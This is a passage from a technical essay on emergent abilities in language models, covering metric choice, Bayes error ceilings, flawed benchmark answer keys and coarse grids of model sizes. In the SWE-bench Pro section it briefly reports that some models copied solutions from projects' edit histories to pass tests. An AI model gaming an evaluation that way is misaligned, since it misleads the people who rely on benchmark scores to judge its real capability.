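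Even so, these are good predictions of rates that an ordinary test could hardly measure. But they don't extrapolate far, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and a 6% pass rate is still near the bottom of the rise. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted HumanEval pass rates with the same kind of formula, adding terms for the number of attempts. They found that extra attempts reduce the negative logarithm of the pass rate faster for models trained with more compute.

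PassUntil works only if random answers have no chance of passing. On a four-option test, they pass a quarter of the time, which hides small gains in skill. Even on the film task, Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions because the titles were common words, such as "it", that small models could produce by accident. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, and extrapolating from a limited number of samples can give badly wrong results. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one common method, a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, often predicted pass rates above 100%.

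### A rise faster than the exact-match law

Measuring rates this small let Hu and colleagues check whether the early part of the curve follows the exact-match law. They used eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015! after four examples. Under the law, a plot of log(−log PU) against log N is a straight line with slope −α. On five of the tasks, the line bent downwards, so α increased with model size. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 tries, which left too few points to judge. Each task had only 20 questions, so any single bend could be noise, but five bends in the same direction are harder to dismiss as noise.

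In these cases of accelerated emergence, finer measurement made the curves continuous and also showed them steepening in a way the standard law would not have predicted.

Hu and colleagues prove that if a task needs several reasoning steps, all of which must succeed, and every step follows the law with its own exponent, the overall exponent shrinks with size. This is the opposite of the effect that the need for several steps is commonly suggested to explain. The losses of the steps add up, and the fast-improving steps soon contribute almost nothing, so the total loss ends up falling at about the rate of the slowest-improving step.

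They tentatively suggest instead that a model contains several learned circuits, groups of components that each carry out one function, and that the best circuit for the task determines the success rate. One circuit might have a loss of 6 on the whole answer in a small model and improve slowly, with an exponent of 0.1. Another might start at a loss of 60 and improve with an exponent of 1. The first is better until the model has grown a little more than tenfold, so success rises only from 0.25% to 0.85% as the model first grows tenfold. After another tenfold growth, the second circuit has a loss of 0.6 and success reaches 55%. The exponent implied by GPT-3's three-digit addition scores increases similarly above 6.7 billion parameters.

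The evidence for this explanation is thin. A curve built from two circuits fits the bends better than a single power law, but it has twice as many free parameters. Nobody looked inside the models for the circuits, and Hu and colleagues describe their validation as "superficial".

### Other tasks, and the trouble with the Brier score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also showed that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump in vision tasks, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result from transformers that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when every image in a group was classified correctly,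 and from image classifiers for handwritten digits. These experiments show that a metric can be enough to produce a jump, but not that it caused the jump in any given language model.

For a broader check they used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and a score that divides the full range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring sizes:

$$E = \pm\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\left[(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right]}}$$

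The score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Results of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 40 give a score of 40, while a steady climb through 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 gives 4. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed a possible emergent jump on any task with any model family. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92% of the jumps in a list that Jason Wei labelled by hand.

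The importance of that 92% depends on what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. If they made up 90% of all results, a 92% share of the jumps would be unremarkable. The paper's warning about chance seems stronger. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, there are tens of thousands of possible curves, and some will look like jumps by chance.

The most direct test outside arithmetic used Google's LaMDA, because its outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal values of 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better.

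In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues object that a better Brier score need not mean more skill. On a four-option test with correct answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half the error, though neither model uses the question to choose its answer. Du and colleagues worked out the guessing baselines for the four LaMDA tasks, assuming the published scores had been divided by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model beat those baselines. If they are right about the scaling, most of the smooth improvement was a move from confident to cautious guessing, and the rise above chance still came only with the largest model.

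An early version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The final version says "possibly responsible for some", which fits the evidence much better.

### Flat starts under graded metrics

Du and colleagues also ran the largest experiment on the other side. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Then they plotted scores on 12 English and Chinese datasets against training loss instead of size or compute. The scores of models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

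Scores on eight datasets improved from the start. Scores on MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. A small test set can't explain this for MMLU, because with 14,042 questions the random error on a score of 25% is under half a percentage point.

For the two exams, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. The probability stayed near 25% until about the same loss at which accuracy began to rise, and then it rose too. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. So the flat start isn't just caused by right-or-wrong marking.

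This is good evidence that early scores on these exams, whether or not the metric is graded, do little to predict the later rise, but it is weak evidence that the rise is sudden. Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually after the threshold, and they plot it against loss, which changes slowly with model size. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a 10% fall in loss requires a model about four times larger. The evidence for the rise also comes from only three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four tests.

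The two camps also disagree about which graded metric to use. Du and colleagues plotted the right option's share of the probability the model gives to the listed options. The model's raw probability for the right answer may have been rising all along. Du and colleagues reply that the raw probability of wrong options rises too, so raw probability doesn't measure whether a model can tell right from wrong. That seems correct as an account of what an exam tests, but raw probability tracks compute more closely, which is an advantage for forecasting. Schaeffer, who also led the mirage paper, and colleagues found that a score becomes less predictable once it depends on the wrong options, and that switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability.

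Results from other groups are similarly mixed. Under the graded score that Wu and Lo used, performance rose smoothly on questions in Persian but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic beyond a certain amount of compute. Sharp changes can also appear even under graded metrics within a single training run, as *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports for grammar tests of BERT, an earlier language model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found sharp changes under graded metrics across runs that differ only in their random seeds.

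### When only the exact answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but argues that this doesn't make them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is of little use, and any rule for awarding it is arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, penalises 37 and 98 equally if each digit is a token.

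Wei also gives counterexamples. On a BIG-Bench task that asks for words in the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend, and he shows several partial-credit metrics that jump at the same model size as the strict metric. So the smoothness that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't extend to every task.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes a related argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. Someone who measured the height of each jump could have predicted that rise. For a long piece of reasoning, though, there may be no similar measure of gradual progress. Success can require many steps in a row, and one mistake can ruin everything after it. With 20 independent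 steps, 90% reliability per step gives a 12% chance of finishing correctly, 95% gives 36% and 99% gives 82%. A forecaster who knew the steps could track each one, but people often can't break a task into steps until somebody has solved it. Barak concludes that even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we might not be able to predict which new tasks it will solve.

The many-step argument needs a qualification, because extra steps, like extra tokens under exact match, delay the rise without making it steeper. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same delay for answers with several fields that must all be right. In its experiments, scores on multi-field answers jumped while scores on single-field answers rose gradually. Barak's point about unknown steps still holds, because a forecaster who doesn't know the number of steps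 can't calculate the delay.

Wei grants that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but says he has seen no substantial evidence that it can. Prediction is difficult because the same average error can go with very different accuracies. Suppose a model's three-digit answers contain one wrong digit on average. If every answer has exactly one wrong digit, exact-match accuracy is zero, but if a third of the answers are wrong in all three digits and the rest are perfect, accuracy is 67%. Even a perfect forecast of the average number of wrong digits would therefore not be enough to predict accuracy.

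Hu and colleagues partly overcame this for code. They used problems that their small models sometimes solved to measure how pass rates depended on the loss on reference solutions, then applied that relation to harder problems with too few passes for a separate fit. This worked well over a 1.6-fold increase in model size. But fitting the relation requires some successes. If no small model ever gets a task right, a falling loss or edit distance shows that the models are improving, but not how large a model must be to succeed.

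## Why does accuracy level off below 100%?

Accuracy can level off below 100% because some questions don't fully determine their answers, so even a perfect predictor would get some wrong. It can also level off because the benchmark marks right answers as wrong, because models don't give their answers in the required form, or because the larger models in a family were trained on too little text. Sometimes the plateau is temporary, and accuracy rises again at larger sizes. These five cases can look the same on a plot of accuracy against model size, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

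### Questions without a certain answer

Suppose a predictor knows, for every input x, the true probability p(y | x) of each possible answer y. Its best strategy is always to give the most likely answer. The Bayes error is one minus the expected probability of that answer:

$$\text{Bayes error} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y\, p(y \mid x)\right]$$

For example, suppose a model reads a date such as 03/04 and must name the month. Suppose also that 70% of writers put the month first, 30% put the day first, and nothing in the text shows which. All days of the year are equally likely. A date such as 03/25 is clear because there is no 25th month. But 144 of the 365 days fall on or before the 12th of a month, and only 12 of those, such as 5 May, read the same both ways. The other 132, or 36% of all days, are ambiguous. The best predictor assumes the month comes first and gets 70% of the ambiguous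 dates right. The Bayes error is therefore 0.36 × 0.3, or about 10.8%, and the highest possible accuracy is about 89.2%.

A larger model cannot get below the Bayes error on average, but a more informative prompt can lower the Bayes error itself. If the text also gave the writer's country, and the country determined the order, the Bayes error would be zero. It is already zero for three-digit addition because the two numbers determine their sum, so it explains none of the gap between GPT-3's 80.4% and a perfect score.

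The ceiling also depends on how the model picks its answers. A model that had learned the exact probabilities but drew its answers from them at random would get 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the ambiguous dates right, and 84.8% of all dates.

### How irreducible loss limits exact match

Ambiguity also puts a limit on loss. A predictor with the exact probabilities still has a positive loss wherever the next token is uncertain, and the average of this is the irreducible loss per token, E. Adding E to the earlier power law for a K-token answer gives

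$$A(N) = e^{-K\left(E + (N/c)^{-\alpha}\right)} = e^{-KE}\, e^{-K(N/c)^{-\alpha}}$$

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so accuracy levels off at exp(−KE). This assumes, as before, that the tokens are independent. The table shows this limit for illustrative values of E.

| Irreducible loss per token, E | One-token answer | Five-token answer | 50-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.1% |
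| 0.01 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.7% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 60.7% | 0.7% |

A longer answer shifts the accuracy curve to the right and, if some loss is irreducible, also lowers the maximum accuracy. The transition width stays the same because irreducible loss lowers accuracy by the same factor at every model size.

The value of E has to come from the task itself. The irreducible loss on ordinary text is a poor substitute because most of it comes from tokens that aren't answers.

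Even with the right E, exp(−KE) only approximates where accuracy levels off. In the date task, a predictor with the exact probabilities has an average loss of 0.221, so the formula gives exp(−0.221), or 80.2%. The predictor scores 84.8% if it draws its answers at random from those probabilities, and 89.2% if it always gives the most likely month. The formula gives too low a figure because it averages the loss over clear and ambiguous dates before converting it to a probability.

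### Estimating Bayes error

For tasks with two possible answers, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, turn the definition directly into an estimate. If c_i is the probability that item i belongs to the first class, the estimated Bayes error over n items is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i,\, 1-c_i)$$

This estimate requires neither a trained model nor the items themselves. With exact probabilities for 10,000 items, Ishida and colleagues' error bound puts the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. Exact probabilities are hard to get, so they used the share of human labellers who chose each class.

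They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, for which another team had collected about 50 labels per test image. They split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways. Each time, the error of the Vision Transformer, an image classifier, was below the estimated Bayes error, which would be impossible if the estimate were right. They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test images, but its error on a fresh test set was still below the estimate.

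Their explanation is that the two sets of labels came from different processes. The original labels began as search terms for full-size pictures, whereas the 50 labellers saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. This made the labellers less certain, which raised the estimate. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the 50 labellers' answers, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it. Disagreement between people measures how hard an image is for them, so a better classifier might still be able to tell what it shows.

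Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, address both this problem and the underestimate that results from having too few labels. With one label per item, each estimated probability is 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is always zero. They show that with about 50 labels per image on CIFAR-10, the average underestimate is at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier bound allowed an error of up to 56 points.

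One method of correcting for labellers whose confidence is off uses one trusted label per item. It sorts the items by the labellers' confidence, then finds the probabilities that best fit the trusted labels without ever decreasing along that order. If the labellers ranked the items correctly, the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of items grows. Probabilities that are right only on average can give the wrong estimate. For example, if two classes are equally common and perfectly distinguishable, giving every item a probability of 0.5 is right on average but yields a Bayes error of 50% instead of zero.

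Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, use a different method, which also works for more than two classes. They train a generator that turns simple Gaussian clouds, one per class, into realistic images by a reversible transformation. Because each image can be turned back into its original point, no information is lost. The images therefore have the same Bayes error as the clouds, and the clouds' Bayes error can be calculated.

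The result is exact for the generated images, but its accuracy for the real ones depends on how closely the generated images resemble them. For CIFAR-10, they calculated a Bayes error of 2.46%, while the best published classifier had an error of 0.3%. On six of their eleven datasets, the best published error was below the calculated minimum.

An estimated Bayes error therefore doesn't set a hard limit on accuracy. If a model's error rate is lower than the estimate, the estimate may be too high, or the model's training data may have included the test. Most of these datasets consist of images, though Ushio and colleagues included ChaosNLI, a set of language questions with 100 human labels each. A similar estimate for MMLU would need many expert answers to each question, plus a correction for the experts' mistakes.

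### A task with a known optimum

A researcher who generates the data can calculate the best possible loss exactly. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) does this for a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. The best predictor uses the symbols so far to work out the probability of each hidden state, then averages the states' next-symbol probabilities, weighted by how likely each state is. Subtracting its loss from a trained model's loss shows how far the model is from the optimum.

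Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, for 10 million steps. The excess loss, which is the loss above the best possible value, kept falling roughly as a power law. A plot of total loss could hide this progress. If the best possible loss were 1.000 and a model went from 1.010 to 1.001, the total would look flat even though the excess had shrunk tenfold.

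The study varied the number of training steps and kept model size fixed, so it doesn't show how closely larger models would approach the optimum. It does suggest that a model can stop short of the ideal in some respects. Farrugia-Roberts also measured how accurately a linear readout of the network's activations could recover the best predictor's probabilities for the hidden states. In a single run of 100 million steps, the readout's error fell, began to rise at about 50 million steps and then seemed to level off. A finite transformer can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly, so it may have converged to a slightly different representation. A simple formula based on that idea reproduced the general pattern but did not fit the measurements.

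### Wrong keys and faulty tests

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on a random 5% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. The missing 5% is part of the Bayes error measured against that key, because nothing in the questions reveals which answers are wrong. Unlike error from real ambiguity, it disappears when somebody corrects the key.

It is tempting to subtract the share of flawed questions from 100% and call the result the ceiling. This works only if models never get credit on flawed questions. Let f be the flawed share, s the accuracy on sound questions and b the share of flawed questions that the marking accepts. Then

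$$\text{accuracy} = (1-f)\,s + f\,b$$

Results on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, show why b matters. In each task, a model must change a real software project, and hidden tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark that was increasingly contaminated. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well and withdrew the recommendation.

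According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

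If models had failed every broken task, the highest possible score would have been about 70%. Yet the best reported score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To reach 80.3%, even a model that solved every sound task would have needed to pass 34% of the broken ones. A model that solved 90% of the sound tasks would have needed to pass 58% of the broken ones.

Part of the reason is that some flaws make a task easier. The tests for some tasks barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. These tasks can't account for the whole excess, because counting them as passes along with every sound task gives at most 75.3% on the engineers' figures and 76.7% on the agents'.

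The best model must therefore have passed some tasks with other flaws, such as tests that require details missing from the instructions. A model might guess such a detail or know it from having seen the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. It is unclear how much such copying contributed to the 80.3%.

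FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a full review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced on 12 June that a new version addressed errors in 42%. According to the change log, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Among the 50 hardest problems, the share with errors was 38%.

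The old ceiling may have been higher than 58%, because some problems that needed correcting may still have been answerable. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Both results would be expected if the old version had often marked right answers wrong.

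Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports a mistake in the wording of one of the benchmark's public problems. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as worded. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, it is worth checking the key for errors before concluding that the models have reached a limit.

### Unusable answers and too little data

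A model can also solve a problem and get no credit. On FrontierMath, it must submit its answer as a short Python function that runs within 30 seconds, and it gets zero if it submits nothing before a limit of one million tokens. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems but fails to submit a valid function for a fifth of those. Its score would be 72%. If larger models solved more problems but still failed to submit valid functions for a fifth of them, their scores could never pass 80%. Counting missing and invalid submissions separately from wrong answers would reveal this. More lenient grading would raise the score without any change to the model.

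Too little training data is harder to see from the answers. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose exponent for model size appeared earlier, also included a term for the number of training tokens, D:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, only the middle term shrinks as the models grow. The loss then levels off at E plus the data term, which can look like irreducible loss. If a similar formula held for a five-token answer and the data term added 0.02 to the loss on each token, exact match would level off at about 90% even with no ambiguity. The GPT-3 and Gopher families could in principle reach this limit, since all their models trained on 300 billion tokens. Training a second model of the same size on more text would show whether data was the limit, because more text can't reduce the Bayes error.

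### How accuracy could pause and rise again

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation of why accuracy might level off and later rise again. In the paper's model, each training text involves several concepts, and the number of concepts a language model can learn is proportional to its size. The language model learns a concept from a text when that concept is the only one in the text it hasn't yet learned. Learning one concept can leave other texts with only one unlearned concept, which can then be learned too. Learning stops when every text that still contains unlearned concepts contains at least two.

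In this account, too little data also limits how many concepts a language model learns. With a fixed training budget, a larger model has to train on less text, so models learn more concepts as they grow, up to a point, and then fewer.

Concepts in turn give the language model skills, which Nayak and Varshney arrange in levels. To acquire a skill above the first level, the language model needs certain skills from the level below and at least one concept connected with the new skill. Two skills on the same level become linked if they occur together often enough in the training text, and skills on higher levels must occur together more often. The language model can combine any two skills connected by a chain of links, even if those two never occurred together.

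Links have little effect until there are enough of them. If skills have on average fewer than one link each, the connected groups stay small. Above one link per skill, a single group begins to take in a large share of the whole level. With an average of d links per skill, that share, γ, satisfies

$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-d\gamma}$$

The share γ is zero up to d = 1, then rises to 58% at d = 1.5, 80% at d = 2 and 94% at d = 3. A task that needs m skills from the level succeeds with probability at least γ^m. For a task that needs four skills, this lower bound is 12% at d = 1.5, 40% at d = 2 and 78% at d = 3.

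A real benchmark probably draws on many levels. If q(l, m) is the share of its subtasks that need m skills from level l, then

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \sum_{l,m} q(l,m)\,\gamma_l^{\,m}$$

One cluster of levels gives a single S-shaped rise, and several clusters give pauses between rises, as with the question thresholds described earlier. Nayak and Varshney calculate an example with 100 levels, in which 40% of the subtasks lie around level 20, another 40% around level 60 and the rest around level 95. The formula implies pauses near 40% and 80%.

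Nayak and Varshney add that thresholds might cluster because advanced skills depend on simpler ones. But they chose the levels and clusters themselves and calculated the curve without testing the explanation on trained language models.

They also suggest that a plateau is a sign that accuracy may jump again. In their model, every plateau below 100% has to be temporary, because there are no ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys and accuracy approaches 100% once all the skills connect. The model shows that temporary plateaus are possible, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular plateau is temporary.

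### Telling a pause from a ceiling

Testing a larger model can prove that a plateau was temporary if accuracy rises again on questions the model hasn't seen. If accuracy stays flat, the plateau could still be temporary, because the next rise may need an even larger model. Fitting a curve to the existing scores doesn't help much, because a curve that can rise only once will put its maximum at the plateau, even if a larger model would score higher.

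The questions that the models get wrong are more informative. If accuracy levels off at 80% because of ambiguity, the errors should fall mostly on questions that well-informed people also disagree about. If it levels off because the remaining questions need harder skills, the errors should fall on clear questions that experts answer reliably, and those questions should share steps that are more difficult. If experts who hadn't seen the answer key agreed with it on nearly all the failed questions, neither Bayes error nor wrong keys could explain much of the missing 20%. The remaining explanations would be a pause in improvement, unusable answers and too little data.

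If a different model scores well above the plateau on the same questions, that is also evidence against a ceiling. But SWE-bench Pro shows that a high score can come partly from lenient tests or copied solutions, so the strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the marking is.

Loss can keep falling after accuracy has reached its ceiling, so a falling loss doesn't prove that accuracy can still improve. In the date task, a model that gives the month-first reading of an ambiguous date a probability of 0.55 already picks the best answer. Raising that probability to the correct 0.70 would lower its loss on those dates from 0.66 to 0.61 without changing any of its answers. A flat graded score doesn't prove that there is a ceiling either, since the one that Du and colleagues tracked on MMLU later began to rise.

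## What does a coarse grid of model sizes hide, and what does it exaggerate?

A coarse grid of model sizes hides how accuracy changes between the sizes tested. If a gradual rise falls entirely between two neighbouring sizes, the plot shows a low score next to a high one, and the rise looks like a jump. A real jump can also go unnoticed if it is part of a longer climb and the scores on either side fit a smooth curve. Dips and pauses can be missed in the same way. Testing more sizes would settle most of these cases, but the missing sizes are often expensive to train.

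### The gaps in real grids

Because the size axis is logarithmic, the gap between two models is best measured by dividing the larger size by the smaller. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested four GPT-3 models, the only ones public in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The gaps are 3.7-fold, 5.2-fold and 26-fold, so the last gap covers more than half of the logarithmic axis between the smallest and largest models.

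Other model families have similar gaps between sizes. Most of the sizes used for the table below come from an appendix to the survey by Wei and colleagues. The parameter counts for Qwen3, a recent family from Alibaba, come from *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026).

| Family | Number of sizes | Smallest and largest | Widest gap | Gap below the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, all sizes | 8 | 125 million, 175 billion | 13.5 | 13.5 |
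| GPT-3, public in 2023 | 4 | 350 million, 175 billion | 26 | 26 |
| Gopher | 6 | 44 million, 280 billion | 39 | 39 |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 417 million, 70 billion | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| PaLM | 3 | 8 billion, 540 billion | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| LaMDA | 13 | 2.1 million, 137 billion | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 6 | 0.6 billion, 32.8 billion | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, the widest gap between model sizes is just below the largest model, and most of the famous jumps occur there. The survey's table of emergent abilities has nine individual results for models that saw only a few worked examples in the prompt, and in seven of them the ability emerges at the largest model in its family. This pattern would be unsurprising even on a perfect grid, because the largest models are the most capable. But it means that most of these jumps cross the widest gap in their grid, so we can tell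 little from the scores about how sharp the rise was.

Recent families have narrower gaps. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Qwen3 sizes as "a smooth continuum". That overstates it, since there are only six models, but no gap exceeds a factor of 2.8. Researchers can get even finer grids at small sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used the public Pythia research models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, where every gap is between 2.2 and 2.6. However, these narrow gaps cover a much lower range of sizes. The largest Qwen3 model in the table has 32.8 billion parameters, less than a fifth of GPT-3's 175 billion.

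### When a gradual rise looks like a jump

Suppose that accuracy on some task follows a logistic curve, the standard symmetrical S, on the logarithmic size axis:

$$A(N) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log_{10} N - 10.5)/0.2}}$$

Accuracy passes 10% at 11.5 billion parameters, 50% at 32 billion and 90% at 87 billion. The transition width is therefore 7.6-fold, which is fairly narrow but far from instantaneous. The four public GPT-3 sizes would give these scores:

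| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.006% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 3.3% |
| 175 billion | 97.6% |

Almost the whole rise happens between the last two models, so the ability seems to appear from nearly nothing. With 13 sizes over the same range, each 1.68 times the one before, the scores from 7.8 billion parameters upwards are 5%, 13%, 31%, 58%, 81%, 93% and 98%. The largest step is 27 points, and most people would call this a quick but continuous improvement.

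A coarse grid exaggerates the lack of intermediate scores, which makes it seem as if a model either has the ability or doesn't. If anything, it understates the steepest slope. Between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the coarse plot rises by 94 points over 1.42 factors of ten, or 67 points per tenfold increase in size, while the true curve reaches 125 points per tenfold increase at its steepest. Leaving aside noise in the scores, a straight line between two points on a curve can never be steeper than the steepest part of the curve between them.

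GPT-3's published scores on two-digit addition show how a coarse grid of model sizes can exaggerate a jump in accuracy and also hide how steep the rise is. On the four sizes that later became public, accuracy goes from 4.1% to 4.5% to 11.9% (at 6.7 billion parameters) to 100% (at 175 billion). The full set of eight also includes a 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.5%, so accuracy did not leap straight from 12% to 100%. But the rise from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters is steeper than the four sizes suggest. Accuracy gained 44 points over that interval, a rate of about 150 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 62 for a straight line from 6.7 billion to 175 billion.

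The coarse grid still provides an upper limit on the transition width. If accuracy never falls as models grow, scores of 3.3% and 97.6% mean that accuracy reaches both 10% and 90% somewhere between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the width is less than about 26-fold. The four scores set no lower limit, because they would be the same if accuracy had switched from 3.3% to 97.6% at exactly 50 billion parameters.

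### When a jump looks like a gradual rise

The opposite mistake requires a curve that is already rising. Suppose accuracy is 10% at 100 million parameters and gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in size. At 3 billion parameters, it suddenly gains another 20 points, perhaps because models of that size learn a procedure that smaller ones lack. A team that tests one size per factor of ten gets the scores in the middle column. The last column is a smooth logistic curve centred on 3.2 billion parameters, with a slope of 1.5 per tenfold increase:

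$$A(N) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5(\log_{10} N - 9.5)}}$$

| Model size (parameters) | Curve with a jump | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 30% | 32.1% |
| 10 billion | 70% | 67.9% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 90.5% |

The two columns differ by about two points at most. With 500 test questions, the random error on a score of 30% is also about two points, so the team would have no reason to reject the smooth curve. The team would report a slow rise with a transition width of about 850-fold, even though a quarter of the total gain came at a single model size.

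Testing two more models, at 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, would reveal the jump. The curve with the jump gives scores of 36% and 62%, a gain of 26 points for one doubling, while the smooth curve gives 43% and 54%, a gain of 11 points. Scores with errors of about two points each are accurate enough to tell the two curves apart.

This works because narrowing the gap between model sizes shrinks a smooth gain but not a sudden one. In the example, the smooth gain adds 20 points across a tenfold gap and 6 across a doubling, while the jump adds 20 points to whichever gap contains it. A single grid can rarely distinguish smooth gains from sudden ones. Adding a model inside a gap and comparing the size of the step before and after is much more informative, provided the score moved by more than the test's noise.

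### Dips, double steps and misplaced thresholds

A dip is even easier to miss than a jump, because accuracy can return to its trend by the next size tested. Suppose a smooth curve has a bell-shaped dip that is 15 points deep at 3.2 billion parameters and at least half that deep over a 2.3-fold range of sizes. At 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, the nearest sizes on a tenfold grid, the dip lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On a grid that doubles from 1 billion, the model with 2 billion parameters would score 6 points below the trend and the one with 4 billion would score 12 points below.

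Wei points to dips of this kind in published plots, where performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Wu and Lo, who used 56 models, reported a rise and fall for easy questions that is also visible only across several levels of scale. A family with three sizes, such as PaLM, could show a dip only if its middle model happened to fall inside it.

A coarse grid can make two separate jumps look like one. Suppose accuracy is 10% up to 10 billion parameters, 50% from there to 100 billion, and 90% above that. The four public GPT-3 sizes would score 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, which looks like a single large jump. Adding the 13-billion model, which would score 50%, would make the rise look steady. Only a further model, with perhaps 60 billion parameters and also scoring 50%, would show the plateau between the two jumps. One extra model that seems to confirm a gradual rise is therefore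 not always enough.

The grid also limits how accurately anyone can locate a threshold. Researchers usually report the first size that scores well above chance, which can overestimate the true threshold by as much as the ratio between that size and the next smaller one. For Gopher's largest model, that ratio is 39. Using the geometric mean of the two sizes limits the error to the square root of the ratio, in either direction, but that is still a factor of 6.3 for Gopher and 3.7 for the full GPT-3 family. If each model were twice the size of the one before, the error would be at most a factor of 1.4.

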